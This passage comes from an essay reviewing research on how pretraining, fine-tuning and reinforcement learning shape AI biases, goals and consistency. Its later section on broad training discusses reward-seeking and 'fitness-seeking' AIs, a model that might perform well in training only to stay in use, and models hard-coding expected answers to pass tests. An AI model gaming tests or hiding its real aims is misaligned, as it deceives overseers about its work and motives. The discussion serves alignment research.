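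Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the instruction data. They tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each combination, because chance alone can change a model's biases somewhat. If instruction data were the main cause of the biases, models tuned on the same data should have had similar ones.

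They measured 32 biases by comparing pairs of prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a resource it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the model's answer shifts in the direction typical of people.

Models with the same base model resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups separate, is close to 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly distinct. It was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by base model, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned.

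But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The biases also depended on tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most models with swapped instructions kept the direction of their base model. Pretraining therefore seems to determine which way tuning will push a model, which is roughly what Itzhak and colleagues mean by a "latent" bias. We can't tell from this experiment whether the pretraining text is responsible, since OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture.

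Later work suggests a mechanism for one family of biases. Models often abandon a correct answer if the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced the effects of four types of hint mostly to the same few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Base models already had these heads and mostly followed hints when the prompt was in plain text. Training on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, none containing a hint, was enough to activate the heads in a chat format. The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in almost every comparison.

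*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also found that post-training increases bias. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, the total proportion of bias was 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. The increase came from what the paper calls shallow bias, while deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level.

Some biases may come from post-training alone. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on questions such as whose military action was justified. It concluded that the models' geopolitical bias entered during post-training, and that the language of the prompt could amplify it. Itzhak and colleagues' result may therefore not hold for every bias.

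*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes two ways a model could pick up biases besides being rewarded for reproducing human errors. It may infer people's preferences wrongly from their behaviour, for instance by assuming that what they bought during a shortage is what they like best. It may also copy behaviour that its training text explicitly calls a mistake. If so, published studies of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, may cause later models to acquire it. The paper suggests that models may imitate a bias less when it would lower their expected gains.

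If pretraining teaches models to imitate people, post-training should make them less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that it does, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants, and measured the probability that models gave to each person's responses. Post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models did in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training on images. The gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

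After post-training, a model's most likely answer matched people's responses less often than before, so the gap can't be explained by post-trained models' more predictable answers and people's erratic ones alone. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning may overwrite the human heuristics that base models have learned.

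That would make the models more rational, but a model can also become less human-like by making mistakes that people don't make, or by making human mistakes more often than people do. For example, people may sometimes defer to a hint, but a model that nearly always does so is both less human-like and less rational. Binz and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with biases that grow during post-training. Their results also depend on what the further training rewards. After its developers tuned Centaur on human responses from an earlier version of the data set, the model predicted people's responses better, even in experiments outside the tuning data.

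### Reinforcement learning and rare successes

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model's actions achieve, so it could in principle remove mistakes that pretraining encourages. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a puzzle simple enough to calculate the best action. A locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. In 95% of games, each try with the key has an 80% chance of opening the chest, and the hammer does nothing. In the other 5%, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed try with the key produces the same message in both cases.

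If a proportion ν of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures of the key, is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ).

With ν = 0.05, π rises from 5% to 21% after the key fails once, 57% after two failures and 87% after three. On the last try, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is better once π passes about 44%. The player should therefore try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

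The researchers trained small networks from scratch to predict the moves in 9 million games. The scripted player in these games knew the odds but matched probabilities, so after two failures it switched 57% of the time. If this is the last try, matching wins about 47% of the time and always switching wins 57%. The networks learned to match as well, because this gives the best predictions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for getting out of the room within a step limit:

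| Situation | Chance that the lock has changed | Chose hammer before reinforcement learning | Chose hammer afterwards | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of locks change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

In each case the networks moved towards the better choice, even when this meant abandoning the usual tool sooner. On new puzzles, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the base model and the best possible policy. An observer could no longer infer the chance of a changed lock from the networks' choices, but the reward didn't depend on whether an observer could do this.

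The results were very different when the corpus rarely showed a timely switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the games with those of a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. When the corpus showed a switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When it showed a switch in 1 of every 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training cut the small probability that the base model gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. The optimiser leaves this mistake in place even though it lowers the selected objective. If the third try is the last, a player who sticks with the key wins about two fewer games in every hundred.

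The reason is how the training algorithm, GRPO, learns from rewards. A model makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt scores 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the successful actions more likely. If all four fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. When the lock has changed, the model can learn to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them uses the hammer and succeeds.

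There were nine rules like the one about the chest, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Most of the 210 runs learned to switch tools either for all nine rules (53 runs) or for none (138), and only 19 learned to switch for some. The successful runs seem to have learned a general skill, "try the other tool after the usual one fails". One run never tried the other tool for a particular rule during training, but its probability of switching tools for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

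Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict, before training began, how likely a model was to learn to switch. They used the base model's probabilities to calculate how many groups in a run should contain at least one winning switch. The chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

The count explains why the same number of attempts can produce different results. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, a run covers only 400 puzzles. If 5% of locks have changed, about 20 of these require the hammer, so at most about 20 groups can contain a winning switch. The model learned to switch in only 1 of 10 such runs, compared with 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4, which cover 25,600 puzzles. Showing each of the same 400 puzzles eight times created enough new groups for the model to learn to switch in all 10 runs.

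More training also helped runs learn the rare switch. When the switch occurred in 1 in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers estimate that half the runs would learn it with about 40 times the original amount. Continuing a run worked better than starting again, with 9 of 10 attempts succeeding in a single long run, but only 3 of 10 ever succeeding when the same amount of training was split into eight fresh starts.

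The figure of 35 applies only to these puzzles and this method of training. The count remained the best predictor when the researchers changed the learning rate, the optimiser, the form of GRPO or the size of the network, but some changes raised the number of groups required. Their largest network had 85 million parameters, and they studied only one kind of mistake. They couldn't repeat the experiment with OLMo-3-7B, a model pretrained on real text, because it won only 60% of ordinary games. Most of its losses came from invalid replies.

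The general lesson is probably more reliable than the number. A mistake may persist because it does little harm, as with the collector who rarely meets a dealer, or because the model almost never tries anything better. Raising the reward for the right action doesn't help if the model never takes it.

### When the environment responds to the policy

More exploration does not help if the rewards depend on what the agent tends to do, and it can even make things worse. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both. Taking both gets you an extra $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box, but people who take only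 the opaque box tend to leave with $1,000,000.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a version with smaller prizes. The predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability p that it takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. On average, taking one box earns 10p and taking both earns 10p + 5, so both boxes always look better by 5. But the average reward for the whole policy is

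p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p = 1. An agent that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5.

Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. Suppose such an agent starts by almost always taking one box, and earns about 10. When it tries taking both boxes, it earns about 15, so it takes both more often. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty more often. Eventually the agent earns 5 from taking both boxes and would earn nothing from taking one, so it has no reason to go back to one.

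They prove that this is a general problem. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. If a value-based agent keeps exploring, learns accurate estimates and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. The optimal policy is not ratifiable, so the agent can't settle on it.

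An agent that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies. The actions it keeps taking must still have equal value, but it may never discover that some other action looks better. It could therefore settle on taking one box, though only because it had stopped exploring. Endless exploration keeps the agent from the best policy here, unlike in the puzzle with the chest, where the problem was too little exploration.

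Bell and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which other drivers learn how a self-driving car behaves. On any given day, careful driving avoids accidents and loses little time. But once drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front and refuse to give way. The company might do better if its cars were sometimes assertive, but a learner that compares actions under current traffic conditions would keep favouring caution.

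Sometimes a value-based agent can't settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find her. If Death knows her policy, her best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the only ratifiable one. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between cities as Death responds.

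An agent can avoid this if its probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. Bell and colleagues tried a version of the problem in which Aleppo is less dangerous and the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. Their smoother agents reliably learned this policy if they reduced the randomness of their choices slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these agents can't settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it. Simulations suggest that the same happens in a game of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, but the researchers couldn't prove it.

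The theorems don't cover the methods developers usually use to train language models, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. But I wouldn't expect GRPO, one of these methods, to avoid the problem, because it compares attempts that all come from the same policy.

In a group of attempts at Newcomb's problem, the predictor is equally likely to fill the box each time, so the attempts that take both boxes earn 5 more on average and GRPO reinforces them.

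Philosophers still disagree about whether taking both boxes is rational and whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable. Under the definitions used here, an agent that always takes both boxes can satisfy every axiom of expected utility, yet it earns half of what it could. The perfect text predictor, by contrast, gets the best possible score while giving inconsistent answers.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. An agent that learned the formula 5 + 5p would take one box. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say its practicality remains to be seen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also argues for evaluating policies more directly, and implements an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans around the lowest expected reward its uncertainty allows. Either way,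 the agent has to learn how the environment responds to its policy, and in the car example, other drivers might take months to notice a change.

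## How can the way values form make behaviour less consistent?

The agents in Newcomb's problem had a single aim, the reward in the boxes. A learned system can end up with several aims, none of which is the selected objective. Its choices then depend on how it combines them, and some ways of combining them produce inconsistent behaviour even when each aim is sensible.

Animals show how several aims can come from one objective. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that present selection pressures don't explain why organisms behave adaptively. Organisms do so only when past selection has built an adaptation and present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter for it. Elsewhere they described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", a phrase that Yudkowsky took up in his essays. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*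 uses taste as an example. Human taste suits a world in which calories were scarce. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, which is known too late for the animal to learn from. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains that a slow outer measure, such as reproductive success or bankruptcy, usually trains and constrains a faster inner measure that may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes drives in the same way. Evolution at first built in fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives like hunger and lust, and the animals worked out how to satisfy them. When a fox's hunger and fear conflict, a drive to leave descendants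 could settle the conflict, but the fox has no such drive.

The fox can have several drives and still be consistent. If it always trades food against danger at the same rate, it ranks all the bins in a street in a single order. The rate may be wrong for a city, because the fox's ancestors never encountered anything that moved like a car. The fox may then leave fewer descendants, but its choices still satisfy the axioms. Its choices would violate them if the rate changed for reasons unrelated to food or danger.

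### How reinforcement ties values to situations

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) says he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce agents whose main aim is reward. He calls these agents reward optimisers, meaning that they reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Textbooks suggest that a trained agent will want reward, because they describe reinforcement learning as maximising a numerical reward.

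His argument concerns methods that adjust the policy directly. The simplest, called REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after each action by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ ln π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. The gradient ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction in which a change of weights raises that probability fastest. The reward determines how far the weights move, but the network need not receive R as an input or represent it anywhere.

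Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Those decisions may have involved thoughts about seeing friends, the nearness of the shop, and the slice on the plate. If none of those thoughts was about reward, the experience does not particularly encourage the person to care about reward. An early version of Turner's essay claimed that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim because the formula guarantees only that a rewarded action becomes more likely in that situation. Various changes inside the network could produce that result.

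A value can become tied to the situation in which it was learned. Suppose a cleaning robot detects whether there is rubbish in view and whether it is in the kitchen. Its score is −3, plus a if there is rubbish, plus b if it is in the kitchen, and it reaches for the floor with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both a and b start at 0, so at first it picks up rubbish about 5% of the time. It earns a reward whenever it does. All its training takes place in the kitchen with rubbish on the floor, so each reward raises a and b by the same amount. Once both reach 3, the robot picks up rubbish 95% of the time in the kitchen, but only 50% of the time in the garden, where b doesn't count.

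Turner and Quintin Pope built a theory of human values on this idea. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, they describe values as "shards", which influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. When someone sees a friend smile, her brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After this has happened enough times, she has a friendship shard, which affects what she does in similar situations. Other rewards create other shards.

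*Shard Theory*, from the Alignment Forum, makes the bolder claim that shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with one another. Such negotiation might explain why people act against their own better judgement. Nothing in the robot negotiates, so this claim needs separate evidence.

Turner also argues that agents tend to protect the values they form early. Suppose the robot now wants tidy rooms and understands that a button on the wall delivers its reward. Pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and then nobody would pick up the rubbish. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people avoid drugs they expect to become addicted to. This argument requires the robot to care about tidy rooms before it understands reward.

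He also points out that evolution selected for fitness but did not produce fitness-maximisers. This is weak evidence of how often the same happens in machine learning, because an algorithm can score thousands of separate attempts by the same network, while natural selection gets one result per life.

The theory seems incomplete as an account of people. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares it with research in psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences that make values less tied to particular contexts. Someone who decides after reading a book that eating meat is wrong may change what she orders in restaurants, buys in shops and cooks at home, even though she was never rewarded for avoiding meat in any of those places.

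### Three values and three ways to combine them

Suppose a woman is choosing between a restaurant, a climbing class and an evening at home. She cares about friendship, health and thrift, and each evening has a score on each:

| | Friendship | Health | Thrift | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Climbing | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Home | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Each value gives a consistent ranking. From best to worst, the order is restaurant, climbing, home for friendship; climbing, home, restaurant for health; and home, restaurant, climbing for thrift.

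If she chooses whichever option is better on most of her values, she prefers the restaurant to climbing (on friendship and thrift), climbing to home (on friendship and health), and home to the restaurant (on health and thrift). A company board can produce the same kind of cycle by voting, because majority rule counts how many votes or values support an option and ignores how strongly they support it. A dealer in bookings could charge her for a series of swaps that left her with the option she started with.

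If she switches plans only when the new plan is no worse on any of her values, she keeps whatever plan she started with, because every switch makes things worse on at least one value. Her preferences are incomplete but contain no cycle.

If she adds up the scores, she ranks climbing first, home second and the restaurant third. Doubling the weight on friendship changes the totals to 24 for the restaurant, 22 for climbing and 15 for home, so the restaurant comes first. Any fixed set of weights gives a consistent ranking, because each option has one total. So an agent can have many values and still satisfy the axioms of expected utility, as long as the weights stay the same and it handles risk consistently.

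Shard theory gives a reason to expect that the weights a person puts on her values will change with the situation. Suppose someone normally weights her values equally, but a message from a friend doubles the weight on friendship for an hour. She has booked a climbing class when the message arrives, and she pays £5 to switch to a restaurant meal with the friend. An hour later the weights are equal again, and she pays £5 to switch back. She is going climbing, as she was at the start, but has £10 less, even though she chose the option with the highest weighted total each time.

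Some changes in weights are reasonable. After a lonely week, an evening with friends may do her more good, so the weight on friendship should rise. She may also learn something from the message, such as that a friend she rarely sees is free tonight. The message causes an inconsistency only if it just reminds her of friendship without changing anything about the three evenings. Even then, the habit of responding to reminders might benefit her on average if they usually come with real opportunities.

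### When every value has a veto

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycle. His example is an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either alone, but won't swap either topping for the other. A committee of two behaves the same way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can block a swap. The smallest committee that can represent a set of preferences has as many members as their "order dimension", which is the number of separate scales needed so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when it is higher on all of them.

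The members don't have to correspond to parts of the agent. Two values with opposite rankings, such as A-B-C and C-B-A, would also block every switch in the example of the three evenings, so an observer who saw only that the woman never changed her plans couldn't tell whether she had three values or two.

Wentworth prefers committees to single utility functions as models because many systems have a hidden internal state. He imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. To describe him, we have to treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, and he cannot swap one for the other. Similarly, a market's response to an offer depends on which traders have become rich. Wentworth hypothesises that humans behave more like such a committee than like a single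 maximiser.

Four years later he changed his mind about whether such committees are stable. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that the members can all gain by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. Two people who share a pizza value the toppings like this:

| | David | John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza on 50 evenings, and each time someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On another 50 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John blocks the first swap and David blocks the second, so they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy ones. If each gives up his veto, they eat 50 anchovy and 50 pepperoni. David's total rises from 200 to 250 and John's from 150 to 200. They have also completed their joint preferences, since together they now rank pepperoni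 above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

The deal can fail if one kind of offer is more common. With 20 mushroom evenings and 80 anchovy evenings, giving up both vetoes would lower David's total from 260 to 220. The remedy in *Why Not Subagents?* is to randomise. If David lets the swap from anchovy to pepperoni go ahead only a quarter of the time, they eat 80 anchovy pizzas overall, as before, but the other 20 are pepperoni instead of mushroom, and each of their totals rises by 20.

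This works because both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The three evenings offer no such gain, because no two of them rank in the same order on all three values. A discount at the climbing centre would change that. Discounted climbing is better than full-price climbing on thrift and no worse on the other two values, so if a woman could get it only by first switching to the restaurant, she would do well to give up some vetoes.

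Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences applies here too, since an agent that can foresee the offers doesn't need a contract. He adds that an agent that can't foresee them never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to change itself. Wentworth and Lorell partly anticipate this reply, suggesting that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead.

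Even then, completing an agent's preferences helps only if some offers are more common than others. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and keeps A with probability p and B otherwise. In half of cases, keeping A means missing an improved version of A, and in the other half, keeping B means missing an improved version of B. The chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Optimisation therefore favours filling such gaps in preferences when the environment offers one chain of swaps more often than its opposite.

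### A wrong goal can be a consistent one

Hubinger and colleagues' agent that heads for red objects instead of doors was hypothetical. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained real agents that failed in this way, and called the failure goal misgeneralisation. One agent learned a video game in which it had to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one helped the agent open more chests. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

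Neither agent needs to be inconsistent. The runner could rank positions by how far right they are, and then nobody could money-pump it by offering it positions. It does badly on the selected objective only because it has learned the wrong goal. The woman with the £5 booking fees, by contrast, wastes money because the weights of her values shift, though none of the values is wrong.

The reward function can itself contain a mistake like the key collector's. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, a company might reward a support agent for solving customers' problems and also for short calls, because short calls usually mean the problem was easy to solve. An agent that maximised the weighted sum of these two rewards might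 hang up on difficult customers, but its behaviour would be consistent because the weights are fixed.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers typically describe goal misgeneralisation as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one people intended. This description fits the runner, but it assumes the system learned a single utility function.

A later study of a maze-solving network raises doubts about that assumption. Langosco's group had trained the network to find cheese that was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner and other colleagues examined it in 2023 and concluded that it pursued several goals, depending on the context. They found eleven channels, or groups of internal signals, that tracked the cheese's position, and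 they could partly control where the network went by altering those channels.

This is good evidence that one score can produce more than one goal, but weaker evidence of inconsistency. Suppose the network treats the cheese as worth 10, the corner as worth 8, and each step as a loss of 1. If the corner is five steps away, going there has a net value of 3. The network will then prefer cheese that is six steps away, for a net value of 4, but not cheese that is nine steps away, for a net value of 1. It would appear to switch between two goals while maximising a single sum. To establish inconsistency, researchers would have to show that the trade-off depends on something irrelevant to both goals, such as the colour of the walls.

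### Does broad training produce a single goal?

The robot learned to tidy mainly in the kitchen because it trained only there. Varied training favours whatever all the rewarded situations have in common. Suppose the robot trains equally in ten rooms, with a separate weight for each. Every reward raises the weight on rubbish, but only a tenth of the rewards raise the weight for any given room, so the weight on rubbish grows ten times as fast as each room's. When the robot reaches 95% in all ten rooms, the weight on rubbish is about 5.5 and each room's weight is about 0.5. In the garden it then picks up rubbish 92% of the time, compared with 50% when it had trained only in the kitchen.

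Different training tasks may have the reward itself in common. Turner concedes that if an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could gain strength from all of them, while each task's own habits gain strength only from that task. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities for other reasons. In 2022 he had not yet analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models, but he has since said that they make reward-seeking more likely than he thought then. These models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the beginning. His argument about the button relied on the opposite order of events.

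The behavioural selection model, proposed by the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that an AI will have motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to select those motivations. Consider a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that grades its work. It might want reward, or it might want something else in the long run and do well in training so that it stays in use. It might also have a jumble of habits, such as writing working code and flattering the grader. All three could earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the score alone which one training will produce.

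Other considerations might favour the single goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning about means. An agent with some distant aim has to work out why a high score today would serve it, whereas a reward-seeker does not. A jumble of habits has a different weakness on long and varied tasks, because it needs a suitable habit for every situation. But gradient descent strengthens what the network already does and has no direct way to replace a working jumble with something simpler.

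Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of agents that aim to perform well in training and evaluations. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Turner interprets some of the same behaviour differently, arguing that a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to do the task, but hasn't shown that it cares about the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model almost never tampered with its own reward function, even though it was gradually encouraged to.

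The two interpretations predict similar behaviour in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in use, depending on their motives. It also warns that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, through which a system might change its own motives.

Experiments on conflicts between a language model's values don't settle the matter either. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Liu, Ghate and colleagues put models in situations where two values conflict, and compared the models' multiple-choice answers with their behaviour in open-ended conversations. In conversation, the models gave less priority to protective values, such as avoiding harm, and more to personal ones, such as the user's autonomy. Shard theory would predict something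 like this, because the two formats could activate different values. But a model whose only aim was to satisfy its graders might do the same if it had learned that graders want different things in each format.

Evidence from inside the network would help distinguish these explanations. The eleven channels in the maze-solver are the clearest example so far, but that network is tiny compared with a language model, and its environment contained only a mouse, walls and cheese. To make an equally good case for shards in a language model, researchers would have to find the parts that carry a particular value, show that some contexts activate them more than others, and change the model's choices by altering those parts alone.

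## How can an observer tell a mistake from an unusual goal?

Researchers can seldom find a system's values by looking inside it, so they usually infer them from what it does. But the same action can be a mistake or a success, depending on those values. Suppose a woman walks past a salad bar and buys a doughnut. She may prefer doughnuts, she may want the salad but give in to temptation, or she may go to that shop every lunchtime out of habit, without wanting anything in particular. If a salad is worth 8 to her and a doughnut 5, she is 3 worse off than if she had bought the salad, but if those values are reversed, she has lost nothing by choosing the doughnut.

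More observations can help. If she could order lunch a day ahead, she would order a doughnut if she prefers doughnuts, but a salad if she usually gives in to temptation. If the shop switched to selling soup, she would keep going in only if she was acting from habit. But these tests assume that she chooses in one of these three ways, and in the same way every time.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without such assumptions, an agent's behaviour is compatible with any preferences. The paper divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which determines what the agent does in each situation. A planner and a reward function explain the agent's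 behaviour if p(R) = π. Some planner fits any given reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π.

Here are three explanations of the woman's lunch:

| Planner | Value of doughnut | Value of salad | Her choice was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | the best possible |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | the worst possible |
| Always takes the doughnut | 0 | 0 | neither good nor bad |

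The difference between the top two rows matters to anyone who wants to help her, even though minimising −R is the same thing as maximising R. A friend who believes the top row will bring her doughnuts, while one who believes the middle row will keep them away.

Watching her for longer won't show whether she is making a mistake or has an unusual goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows her whole policy. They also apply an earlier theorem to an assistant that must act for someone without knowing her goals. Whatever the assistant does, she might have a goal for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

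Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the woman's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Applying its planner to its reward gives her policy, and a little more code turns that policy into any of the three kinds of explanation in the table. If the extra code takes 100 bits, each of the three takes at most 10,100. A realistic account of her tastes, habits and weakness for sugar might take 12,000. The standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, which would make the realistic account at least 2¹⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than each of the other three.

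Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account is longer. They argue that it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify what is rational in cases where people disagree, such as Allais's gambles. The comparison of lengths also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language with a one-letter name for the realistic account.

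The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on the conjecture. Changing the sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite takes very little code in any ordinary language, so even if the realistic account were the simplest, the reversed version would be almost as simple.

People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

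The objective a system was optimised for does not by itself supply the missing assumption, because the system may have a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about the idea that human biases are shortcuts that worked well in ancestral environments. They reply that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Similarly, the game-playing agent that collected keys it had no use for planned badly if its goal was to open chests, but well if its goal was to collect keys. Researchers can count the chests it failed to open and so measure how far its behaviour fell short of the selected objective, but they need a further assumption to call that behaviour a mistake by the agent's own standards.

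### Hungry starlings

An observer can call a violation of the axioms a mistake only by assuming that the agent's wants stayed the same between choices. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her irrational, because she is no longer hungry.

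Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik tested whether hunger could explain why a poor third option, called a decoy, sometimes changes the preference between two others. Their starlings pecked at coloured keys for food. The two main options gave the same amount of food per second of waiting, and the two decoys gave half as much:

| Option | Units of food | Wait | Units per minute, counting the 60-second break after each trial |
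| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large reward | 5 | 10 seconds | 4.3 |
| Small reward | 2 | 4 seconds | 1.9 |
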